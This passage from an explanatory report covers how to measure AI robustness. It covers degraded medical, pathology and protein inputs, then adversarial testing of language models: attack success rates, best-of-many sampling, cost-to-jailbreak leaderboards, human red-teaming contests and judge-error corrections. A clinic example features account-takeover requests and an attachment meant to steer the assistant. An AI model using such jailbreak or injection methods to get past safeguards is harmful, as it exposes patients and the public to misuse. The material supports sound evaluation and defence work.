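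In medicine, the drop in accuracy misleads in the other direction. SigLIP's drop was about the same as CLIP's (0.99), but SigLIP made 3.4 times as many errors on damaged images because its accuracy on clean images was only 59%, compared with 97% for CLIP.

The later study added two models that generate text, LLaVA and Gemma, and found that no model was best everywhere. It reports a correlation of about −0.90 between flip rate and accuracy over all models, domains and corruptions, and recommends flip rate as a substitute for accuracy when labels are missing. This correlation can arise because heavier damage both lowers accuracy and causes more flips. Flip rate is therefore useful for finding which faults hurt a given model, but the driving results show that it can still rank models in the wrong order. A buyer should label at least a few hundred items before using flip rate to choose a model.

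### MedFM-Robust

Tests that use only general image faults miss problems specific to medical imaging, such as metal streaks in CT scans. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulates 12 general faults, such as noise and blur, and 28 specific to medical imaging, including ghosting in MRI, acoustic shadows in ultrasound and uneven stains on pathology slides.

Each of the five severity levels covers a range of values on the structural similarity index, which compares the patterns of light and dark in two images and equals 1 if the images are identical. The mildest level runs from 0.90 to 0.98 and the most severe from 0.50 to 0.59. For each fault, a search finds the strength that brings the similarity between the degraded image and the original into the required range. This puts different faults on one scale, but that scale doesn't necessarily reflect medical importance. For example,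 a slight rotation misaligns almost every pixel but may hide nothing from a radiologist.

The benchmark has four tasks. Vision-language models answer questions about images, write captions, and draw a box around a structure named in a prompt. Separate segmentation models trace the exact outline of a tumour, polyp or other structure.

In segmentation, 9 of the 15 most damaging faults were specific to medicine, and Cui and colleagues conclude that general robustness tests may underestimate the risk. The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because they describe the segmentation tests as covering 19 kinds of fault, so a "top 15" would leave out only four. Their detailed results show at most a small difference between medical and general faults. Segmentation models are scored on overlap, which is the area shared by the traced and true outlines divided by the total area the two cover. With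 full retraining, MedSAM's average overlap fell by 0.026 under medical faults and 0.021 under general ones, while SAM-Med2D's fell by 0.020 and 0.021. The better reason to include medical faults is that some of them, such as movement during a retinal scan or reflections in an endoscope image, were among the most damaging of all.

On questions about images, Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest clean accuracy, 67.0%, but lost more than half of that, 36.1 points, when the inputs were degraded. The medical models lost less than 20% of their accuracy, and MedGemma lost only 3.1 points. But OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, also a general-purpose model, fell only from 50.0% to about 44%, so whether a model is general-purpose or medical doesn't determine how robust it is. Newer models have replaced both Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini.

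Gemini's result also needs checking before anyone relies on it. The losses of Gemini, GPT-4o-mini and MedGemma alone should bring the average over the five models to at least 9 points, but Cui and colleagues report an average loss of around 8 from the worst single faults. Their average may leave Gemini out. A buyer would also want to know how many of Gemini's lost answers were wrong and how many were refusals or answers the grading program couldn't read.

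Robustness varied as much between tasks as between models. MedGemma was steady on questions, but its score for locating structures fell from 65.4% on clean images to 22.3% on degraded ones. Cui and colleagues had adapted it for that task with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA did badly in segmentation too, with an average loss of 0.048 against 0.025 for full retraining. The general models, which had no such training, located almost nothing even on clean images. A hospital that adapts a model to its own scans should therefore repeat the tests on degraded images afterwards, since the adaptation may have improved accuracy on clean images but made the model more fragile.

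Caption scores hardly changed when the inputs were degraded, but the main score, BLEU, measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with a reference text, so a caption that says "left lung" instead of "right lung" scores only slightly lower.

### Pathology and biological models

Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, compared twelve pathology models and two older image networks under eleven kinds of damage, mostly on detecting tumours in small patches of tissue. Their summary measure, the Perturbation Performance Index, averages a model's performance over L increasing strengths of damage:

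PPI = (1/L) Σ<sub>l</sub> AUC(τ<sub>l</sub>)

AUC is the chance that the model gives a random tumour image a higher score than a random healthy one, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Noise, brightness changes and compression lowered AUC to roughly 0.4 to 0.6, and stain changes lowered it to between 0.6 and 0.75. Blur, rotation, cropping and zoom left it between 0.8 and 1.0.

That is nearly the reverse of what Saxena and colleagues found for everyday images, where turning a picture upside down did more harm than almost any amount of noise. This makes sense because tissue on a slide has no right way up. A fault that ruins one application may be harmless in another, so it is better not to borrow a list of faults from a different field.

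The test method also explains part of the pattern. For each image, Yajnik and colleagues searched for the version of the damage that hurt the model most, so they measured worst cases, not typical ones. They chose the pixel noise using the model's internal gradients, which show which changes do the most harm, but tried random settings for rotation and cropping, so the noise was better targeted. A laboratory worried about an ageing scanner should expect smaller losses from ordinary noise.

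Model size was a poor guide to robustness. Its correlation with the index ranged from 0.15 to 0.55 across the four datasets, and gains levelled off beyond about 300 to 600 million parameters. Robustness alone is little reason to pay for the largest pathology model.

In *Bio-Foundation Models Are Not Yet Robust to Biologically Plausible Perturbations*, Duan and Zhang reported 2,128 experiments on eleven models that work with proteins and microscope images. They separated faults in the data, such as missing parts of a protein, from choices made while preparing the data. One protein model, GearNet, first turns a structure into a network of neighbouring points. When the researchers searched for the most damaging small change to that network, altering about 1% of it cut the model's score from 0.7 to 0.1. Two laboratories using the same model and protein could get different answers because of a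 software setting.

When predicting what enzymes do, GearNet also lost between 6 and 15% of its accuracy under faults that barely affected BLAST, an older program that looks up similar sequences. The comparison is a little unfair because one of the faults was noise in the atoms' coordinates, which BLAST doesn't use. But if one part of a buyer's input is often damaged, a tool that doesn't need that part may be the safest choice.

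No protein model withstood every perturbation. ESM3 and ProNet both failed under heavy coordinate noise, but mislabelled protein units broke only ESM3, which relies more on the sequence. The conference abstract, *(Be Cautious!) Bio-Foundation Models Are Not Yet Robust to Biologically Plausible Perturbations*, singles out CryoDRGN, which reconstructs molecules from electron-microscope images, as surprisingly robust even in the worst case. Duan and Zhang's figures support this for a deliberate attack on the pixels, which left the resolution at 3.5 ångströms. But shifting the images at the highest severity worsened it to 64.7 ångströms, too coarse to show a molecule's structure.

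### Does clean accuracy predict accuracy on degraded inputs?

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) come close to claiming that the most accurate model on clean inputs is always the most robust, which would let buyers skip testing on degraded inputs. They gave nine open-weight models 100 questions from each of six datasets, with each question in 24 versions that varied the wording, the number of worked examples, stray characters and the randomness of the output. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness, and they suggest that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately.

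High accuracy alone doesn't explain the effect. On IMDB, an easy test of judging whether film reviews are positive, the models were 95 to 97% accurate. They were fully consistent on 81 to 94% of the reviews, compared with the 33 to 54% expected if their mistakes had fallen at random across the versions.

But the 92.4% figure comes from pooling easy and hard datasets, with average accuracy ranging from 97% on IMDB to 45% on graduate-level science questions. Much of the relationship could arise because models are more consistent on easy tasks. A buyer wants to compare models on a single task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were about one point apart in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%.

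Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also reproduce results for 14 older models on questions about tables. Kendall's tau between the models' accuracy and robustness rankings is 0.78 on an easy set, but only 0.34 on FinQA, a harder set about company finances. On FinQA, Llama 3.1 8B has the highest robustness score but the lowest accuracy, at 4%, so its consistency was mostly in giving wrong answers.

A model's robustness also depends on the kind of fault in its input. All 24 versions kept the meaning of the question, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues say their conclusions may not extend to changes that alter the meaning or to deliberate attacks. In *RAGStress*, five models answered between 98.6% and 100% of 700 questions correctly when they had accurate reference documents. After the testers planted factual errors in the documents, Claude Opus still answered 74.7% correctly, while another model answered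 only 29.9%, even though it had answered more questions correctly than Claude Opus without any documents. An outdated medication list attached to a patient's message would also give a model false information.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar divide among forecasting models. They compared rankings with Spearman's ρ, which, like tau, runs from −1 to 1. The clean ranking held almost perfectly under brief shocks to the data (ρ = 0.93), but these shocks raised no model's typical error by more than 18%, so they could do little to change the order. When readings went missing during a lasting change in the system, ρ fell to 0.03. They placed the faults where forecasts were most sensitive to them. The result also may not carry over to language models.

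Even changes that preserve an input's meaning can change how models rank. In the triage study, GPT-4o was the most accurate model on the original cases, at 91.7%, but its accuracy fell by 10.1 points when patients described their symptoms more colourfully. MedGemma was the least accurate on the original cases, but its accuracy never fell by more than 3.6 points.

Clean accuracy is still informative. In DeepBench's medical and food tests, for example, it ranked the three models in the same order as mCE did. But using it as a first filter is risky. A hospital that used the MedFM-Robust questions and rejected every model that scored below 60% on clean images would have kept Gemini 2.5 Flash, which fell to 30.9% on damaged images, and rejected GPT-4o-mini, which stayed at about 44%.

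## Testing with adversarial inputs

A program that adds typing errors to the clinic's messages adds the same errors for every model. An attacker, however, adapts to each model's responses by rewording refused requests and giving up on goals that look hopeless, so two models under attack rarely receive the same inputs. To compare them fairly, an evaluator has to hold four other things constant.

The attacker must have the same goals for every model, such as getting an opioid refill or extracting another patient's address. They also need the same attack budget and the same access to each model, including whether they can see its replies. The evaluator needs one stopping rule for all the models, because a tester who stops testing one model after an hour without success, but spends a day on another that seems close to failing, will find more failures in the second even if the two are equally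 robust.

### Fixed attacks, adaptive programs and human testers

A fixed attack set is a list of hostile inputs that an evaluator prepares in advance and sends unchanged to every model. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44% of 1,849 prompts seeking help with cyber misuse. Every closed frontier model did so on less than 16% of the prompts, and the two best on less than 1%.

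Fixed sets of attacks are easy to rerun, but they are fair only if nobody tuned them to one candidate. If an evaluator collects attacks by breaking model A and then uses them to compare A with B, A will look worse because the evaluator kept only attacks that work on A. Old attacks can make a model look more robust than it is, because developers patch the ones that circulate widely. A buyer should also check whether a headline score mixes attacks with other tests. The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis, for example, combines its own test of common adversarial techniques with four public evaluations.

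An adaptive program uses each response to choose its next attempt. The inputs therefore differ between models, so a fair comparison must give the program the same budget against each one. Even then, a program developed against one company's models may work better against those models than against others.

Human testers can invent attacks that no automated test includes, but their skill varies and they need an incentive to keep trying. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public contests in which people attack anonymous models, so contestants can't single out a brand they dislike. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the relaunched contest offers $300,000 in prizes. Prize money is part of the attack budget, so a larger prize for breaking one model would make that model look weaker. Testers also improve with practice, so a clinic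 that hires a few should give each one the models in a different order.

Zou (2025) argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that fixed tests create a false sense of security. Zou works at Gray Swan, which sells an alternative, but the argument is sound because real attackers learn from refusals. A fixed set is still a reasonable first filter, since a model that fails against old, unchanging attacks is unlikely to do better against an attacker who adapts.

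### What an attack success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares an attack success rate to the survival rate in a drug trial. Evaluators use a test to learn about future attacks, just as doctors use the trial to learn about future patients. In both cases the observed rate estimates an underlying probability, which the paper calls α.

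A formal threat model, (s, D, C), consists of three choices. The success criteria, s, specify which responses count as a success for the attacker. The goal distribution, D, specifies what attackers want and how often. The conditions, C, cover the attacker's access, information, resources and other constraints. The attack success probability, α, is the chance that an attacker working under C achieves a goal drawn from D, as judged by s.

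Two attack success rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities and each test measures its probability accurately. A trial that compared three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another would fail the first requirement however many patients it enrolled. A confidence interval wouldn't fix this, because it accounts only for sampling error. The second requirement fails if, for example, the judge makes more mistakes on one model's responses than on another's.

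The clinic's two attackers need separate threat models. The limits below are invented:

| | Thief using a patient's account | Supplement seller |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | An opioid refill, or private details from the record | A recommendation for the seller's pills |
| Success criterion | The draft supports the refill or reveals the details | The draft recommends the pills |
| Access | Message box, with replies visible | Attachment only, with no replies |
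| Budget | 20 messages | Unlimited practice elsewhere, then one leaflet per patient |
| Stopping rule | First success or 20 messages | Leaflet sent to 200 patients |

Averaging the two success rates would give a number that describes neither attacker. The seller's practice also matters. Zou reports that between 15% and 50% of attacks remain effective across different models, so practicing on a different chatbot may still help.

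A comparison can be invalid if some of the requests it treats as harmful are not. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an earlier study's 160 supposedly harmful requests and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests meant to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities, they judged only one a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A model that answered the acceptable requests received a worse score for giving useful answers. The clinic would make the same mistake if it counted advice on safely reducing an opioid dose as a successful attack. Oathout and colleagues recommend agreeing on what counts as a violation before testing starts.

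### One try against the best of 392

Chouldechova and colleagues show how much the number of tries can distort a comparison. An earlier study tested two attack methods on Meta's Llama 2 13B and reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study's method collected 392 responses to each harmful request, and a scoring program picked the one most likely to count as a success. The rival refined its attack over 500 steps but then collected only one response per request.

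Suppose a single try has a probability p of achieving a goal, and each try is independent of the others. The chance that all K tries fail is (1 − p)<sup>K</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>K</sup>

If an attack succeeds on 1% of single tries (p = 1%) and the evaluator counts only the best of 392 tries (K = 392), its measured success rate would be 98%. The new method may still be better than its rival, but we can't tell from the two published rates. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest also scoring the rival method on the best of 392 of the attacks it built along the way.

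They also tested how often an attacker could succeed through repetition alone. They sent the 160 requests undisguised to Llama 2 7B, drew 50 responses to each, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The earlier study, which used a different judge, had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on that model. Llama 2 is now very old, and many of the requests were fairly harmless, so a buyer should disregard the exact rates. But an evaluator who gives an attacker 50 tries per request should also report the success rate from sending each request undisguised 50 times.

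### How extra tries can reverse a ranking

The number of tries can also change which model looks safer. Suppose every goal has a 2% chance of success on each try against model A. Against model B, 10% of goals always succeed and the other 90% never do. The share of goals that an attacker achieves at least once is then:

| Tries per goal | Model A | Model B | More robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | A |
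| 5 | 9.6% | 10% | A |
| 6 | 11.4% | 10% | B |
| 10 | 18.3% | 10% | B |
| 100 | 86.7% | 10% | B |

The ranking reverses at the sixth try. A is somewhat weak on every goal, so an attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed. B fails completely on a few goals, and retrying the others doesn't help the attacker. The clinic should avoid B if those few goals include opioid refills, unless it can block such requests some other way, but B is the better choice if they include only rude limericks.

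In general, goals differ in difficulty. Write p<sub>g</sub> for the chance of success on goal g in one try. The share of goals achieved within K independent tries is the average over the goal distribution:

α<sub>K</sub> = E<sub>g from D</sub> [1 − (1 − p<sub>g</sub>)<sup>K</sup>]

This number depends on how p<sub>g</sub> varies across goals, as well as on its average. Chouldechova and colleagues ran Llama 2 models under 49 settings. The single-try success rate stayed near 20% under most of them, but the best-of-49 success rate rose under some because more goals had moved from almost no chance of success to a small one.

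Measured results also differ from what a single p would predict. VentureBeat reports that attacks by Gray Swan's adaptive program on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every goal had a 4.7% chance on each try, the formula would give 38% after ten tries and 99% after a hundred. The lower measured figures suggest that some goals were much harder than others, which puts the model somewhere between A and B. (VentureBeat also attributes the 4.7% to a second Gray Swan test, so the exact setting is uncertain.)

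A buyer can't use a developer's attack success rate for one try to calculate the rate for a hundred, or compare rates measured over different numbers of tries. VentureBeat contrasts Anthropic's campaigns of up to 200 attempts with the 5% that OpenAI's o1 scored for malicious code on a single attempt. It advises buyers to ask for success rates at 50 and 200 attempts. Rates at one, five and ten attempts would be more useful to a clinic that locks accounts quickly.

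### The cost of breaking a model

An attacker's budget can also be measured in money. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a reusable attack that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a field. In July, it tested four models then at the frontier (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*), using 72 requests in each of five fields, 360 in total: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

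The testers prepared 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly by adapting public ones. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester chose another 500 combinations. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they tested in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests in a field, where it had to succeed on at least half. It then had to succeed on at least half of 24 new requests, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. The first stage rejects few good attacks, since one with a true success rate of 75% would pass it about 97% of the time.

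| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated above $14,000 |

An attack counts in this table if it was universal in at least one field. Neither Grok nor Gemini had a universal jailbreak in biology. However, FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, describes Grok's $58 attack as working in every field and gives $24 as the cost in cyberattacks, Grok's weakest field.

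Testing only with plain requests would have hidden most of these differences, including the one between Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol. When the testers sent each request ten times without any attack, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol each complied with one of the 360, Grok with 15 and Claude with none.

The test conditions differed slightly among the four models. Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol used medium reasoning in the first stage and high reasoning afterwards, while Grok and Gemini used high reasoning throughout. Timm and colleagues argue that this can't have changed the ranking, because only models that withstood the attacks had the lower setting. That is reasonable if extra reasoning makes a model harder to break. Limits on response length also differed, but under the shortest limit the testers noticed possible truncation in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

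The dollar figures are less reliable than the ranking. Each figure on the leaderboard is the money spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. But a real attacker needs only one jailbreak, and the count can include minor variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also calculated the cost for an attacker who tries candidates in random order, screens each on eight requests, confirms the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first that passes. They corrected this estimate for near-duplicates.

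By this method, breaking Grok cost $102 to $206, depending on the field, and Gemini $307 to $581, leaving out biology. Cyberattacks, Grok's cheapest field by the first method, became the most expensive of the four in which it broke. If the attacker skipped the screening, Grok's cost rose to between $719 and $954. The order of the models stayed the same each time, so a buyer can use the ranking but shouldn't treat $24 or $58 as a market price. These sums also cover only the use of the model, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, measures expert labour instead and puts one model's resistance to requests for biological misuse at about five hours of an expert's time, which could easily cost more than $58.

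The $14,000 figure needs even more care because it is based only on failed attacks. If none of n randomly chosen attacks works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of all such attacks work. An attacker would therefore have to try at least about n/3 of them on average, or about 333 if n is 1,000. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each attack gives the lower limit. This limit depends on how much FAR.AI tested as well as on the model, so it doesn't show that Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally robust.

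It also doesn't apply to other kinds of attack, so it can create the false sense of security that Zou warned about. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which they describe as powerful but often more complex and expensive. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks, though it was one of the two models that withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks.

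Cost to break is most useful to a buyer who will offer a powerful model to the public, because one reusable jailbreak could cause harm many times. It also helps a government agency that wants to exclude the weakest candidates. FAR.AI's figures are less useful to the clinic, because its thief wants opioids rather than a nerve agent, but the clinic could calculate its own. If getting a fraudulent refill costs $30 in effort and the pills sell for $500, the safeguards won't deter many thieves.

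### Breaks per attempt

Contests with human testers usually report the success rate per attempt. In the November 2026 contest on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. The success rates ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan counts 26 tested models in the contest's totals but ranks only 24 by success rate, and doesn't explain the difference.

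A buyer worried mainly about opportunists can use these rates to estimate how often attacks will succeed. A public chatbot that receives 10,000 hostile messages a month would be broken about 30 times at the lowest rate and 1,140 times at the highest. The real numbers could be quite different, because contestants have prizes to win and more patience than most users. Even so, only 1,179 contestants, about a quarter, broke any model.

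The success rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Gray Swan counts every user message in the November contest, so an attacker who sends nine messages to set up an attack and succeeds with the tenth has a success rate of 10%. In an earlier Gray Swan contest with eight models, an attack had to succeed in several test cases to count. Participants made 64,844 submissions, of which 4,389 succeeded, or about 7%. The models produced 606,345 responses in that contest, and the rate per response was 0.7%.

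Attack success rates from different contests can't show whether models are improving. Gray Swan (2025) reported 62,000 successful attacks in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, or 3.4%. The fall to 2.8% in November 2026 could reflect safer models, harder goals, less skilled participants or a different definition of an attempt.

Measuring breaks per attempt would also hide the reversal between the hypothetical models A and B. An evaluator who made 100 tries at every goal would record the same rates as with one try, 2% against A and 10% against B, so A would still look safer.

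A simple count also gives every break the same weight, whether it produced an insult or a working cyberattack. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade each jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. For the clinic, a break that reveals one appointment time should count for less than one that works on every patient's record.

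### The average number of attempts

The success rate no longer helps compare models when attackers eventually break almost all of them. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attackers broke all 13 models at least once, so whether attackers had ever broken a model couldn't distinguish it from the others.

*LLM Robustness Leaderboard v1* (2025), by the French company PRISM Eval, compares models by the estimated average number of attempts needed to get a harmful response. The company's adaptive program reached a 100% success rate against 37 of 41 models, so the success rate doesn't distinguish those 37, but the average number of attempts varied more than 300-fold across models. The method is still useful to buyers, but the ranking no longer is because the models date from early 2025 or before.

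If each try has the same chance p of success, an attacker needs 1/p tries on average. Against model A, where p is 2% for every goal, that average is 50. Against model B, the attacker succeeds on the first try for a tenth of the goals and never succeeds on the rest, so the rest have no finite average. An evaluator who averaged only over the goals achieved would report 50 for A and 1 for B, leaving out the 90% of goals that the attacker never achieves against B. A useful report would therefore also give the number of goals never achieved and the number of tries the attacker made before giving up.

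The average number of attempts needed to break a model is a useful measure for a buyer who can detect repeated attacks and stop them. A bank that suspends an account after several suspicious requests gains a lot from a model that takes 50 attempts to break instead of three. But the average can mislead, because some attackers succeed early. If the clinic locked an account after five tries at a refill, a thief would succeed against model A 9.6% of the time, even though its average is 50. The clinic should therefore ask for the share of goals achieved within five tries, and use the average only if nobody can supply that figure.

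## Grading the models' responses

Every attack success rate depends on how a grader decides which attacks succeeded. Suppose a thief posing as a patient asks for an early opioid refill, and the clinic's assistant drafts, "I've passed your request to the doctor, who will be in touch." One grader might count this as supporting the refill, and another as politely putting the thief off. If each model produces a few dozen drafts like this, the grader's choice can determine which model looks safer.

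### What counts as a failure

A judge reads a response, usually alongside the request, and applies a rule. A program can check multiple-choice answers against a key, but the multiple-choice format can change how a model behaves. Programs also make mistakes. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) describes a small DeepSeek model that scored almost zero on a test of social bias because it often began its responses with words such as "Okay" instead of the letter A, B or C.

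Most safety tests produce free text, which is slow and expensive for people to grade, so evaluators usually have another model grade it. They give this judge model the request, the response and written instructions that define a failure. The judge returns a label or a score, and evaluators using scores also have to choose a cutoff for failure.

Whether a response is harmful often has no single correct answer, unlike most factual questions, such as whether ibuprofen can strain the kidneys of a patient on lisinopril. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, looked at the prompts on which judges disagreed most. Some asked how people use surveillance cameras or data breaches to obtain private information. Some judges failed any response that gave a substantial explanation, while others failed only those that gave specific instructions. The stricter rule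 might suit a chatbot for teenagers, and the looser one a chatbot for security staff.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also measured how much such rules matter. They collected responses from 13 models and passed the same responses to the judges of five public benchmarks, all of which base their categories of harm on AI companies' usage policies. These are the results for one set of prompts:

| Judge taken from | What the judge counts as a failure | Share of responses failed |
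|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | An answer that is specific and convincing | 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Compliance that breaks a policy, scored 4 or 5 out of 5 | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

A buyer would think the models were dangerous from the first row alone, but might think them fairly safe from the last. The ForbiddenQuestions judge is also useless for choosing between models, because it fails nearly every response from all of them.

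The clinic can reduce this problem by writing rules about facts that are visible in the draft. Two clinicians may disagree on whether a draft is "unsafe", but they will nearly always agree on whether it mentions the patient's chest tightness to the nurse. They should grade the same 50 drafts separately, then rewrite any rule that led them to different grades.

### How judge errors distort a comparison

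A judge can misapply even a clear rule. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a judge's mistakes with two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes.

Suppose a share α of attacks truly succeeds. The judge counts a share TPR of those, plus a share FPR of the remaining 1 − α. The attack success rate that the evaluator should expect to see is therefore:

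expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time against both of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate, α | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 0.38 + 0.08 = 46% | 0.45 + 0.15 = 60% |

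Model B looks 14 points worse than model A, although the two are equally robust, because the judge is more likely to label B's responses harmful. Testing more attacks wouldn't help, since both observed rates would converge on the wrong values. It also isn't enough for a report to state that the judge is 80% accurate on every model.

If the judge had the same TPR and FPR for both models, it would shrink the measured difference between them but keep their order. The measured gap would be the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, a number called Youden's J. With a J of 0.6, a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 6 points.

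In practice, judges' errors vary from model to model. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models. In the same study, a jailbreak's success rate under a rule-based judge was 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the ranking.

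False positives matter most when the models are robust. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. The expected ASR is 5.85%, and about 85% of the counted successes are false positives. A model with a true rate of 2% is twice as vulnerable, but its expected ASR is 6.7%, only slightly higher.

Repeated tries make the judge's mistakes matter more, because evaluators usually count a goal as achieved if the judge flags any response. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent, an attacker who collects 100 harmless responses has a 63% chance of a false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives an example in which an attack based on heavy resampling looked like the strongest tested, but was the weakest after correcting for false positives. The clinic should have a person read each flagged draft before counting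 the goal as achieved, and continue the attack if the flag was a mistake.

That study also checked the accuracy of four safety judges by comparing their verdicts with human labels on 6,642 responses, which four open-weight models had given under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. Their accuracy also depended on which model's responses they were grading. The judge from HarmBench correctly graded 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

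These figures make judges look worse than they would in an ordinary test. People labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most plain refusals, the easiest responses to grade. The four judges are also specialised models that are now fairly old. But on several kinds of request, they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Newer judges may have the same problem, so agreement within a panel of judges doesn't replace human labels.

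### Correcting for judge errors

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, the formula for expected ASR can be solved for the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For model A this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 50%, and for model B (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 50%, so the false difference disappears. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Rogan and Gladen derived it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges.

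People label a sample of responses, called a calibration set, to find the judge's error rates. Each rate is a simple proportion, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out. If people find 40 successful attacks in the sample and the judge counted 36 of them, the true positive rate (TPR) is 90%.

The evaluator needs a separate calibration set for each model. Using A's error rates to correct B's score would give (0.60 − 0.16)/0.60 = 73%, which would widen the false gap between the models from 14 points to 23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case, using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33.0 points behind, and its 95%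 confidence interval, from 19.4 to 49.3 points behind, excluded the true difference.

Using separate error rates removed the false certainty but gave an interval too wide to be useful, from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a J of 0.09. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error in the data. A 3-point error in the observed rate becomes 5 points after correction when J is 0.6, and 30 points when J is 0.1.

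Another method, PPI++, copes better with a weak judge. It starts from the rate that people found in the labelled sample and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on the other responses:

corrected rate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the other responses − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

Suppose clinicians find failures in 10% of the labelled drafts, and the judge flags 14% of those drafts and 16% of the rest. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 11%. The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a useless judge gets a λ near zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. In the biology case, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends making weaker claims when the judge is this poor, instead of picking whichever estimator gives the most convenient answer.

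Any of these corrections can fail if there are too few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether the items models recommended were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, an error rate was estimated from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

The clinic could easily run into this problem, because a random sample of a robust model's drafts may contain hardly any failures. It can instead sample flagged and unflagged drafts separately. Suppose the judge flags 60 of 1,000 drafts. Clinicians read all 60 and confirm 45 failures, then read 100 of the other 940 at random and find one more. The estimated total is 45 + 940 × 1/100, or about 54 failures in 1,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from extrapolating from the one failure found among the unflagged drafts, so any extra reading should go to those drafts.

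Reading only the flagged responses would take less work, but it would miss any failures that weren't flagged. The correction in *A Coin Flip for Safety* has this limitation because it multiplies each success rate by the share of flagged responses that people confirmed, which can lower the rate but not raise it.

### Changing the judge or the prompts

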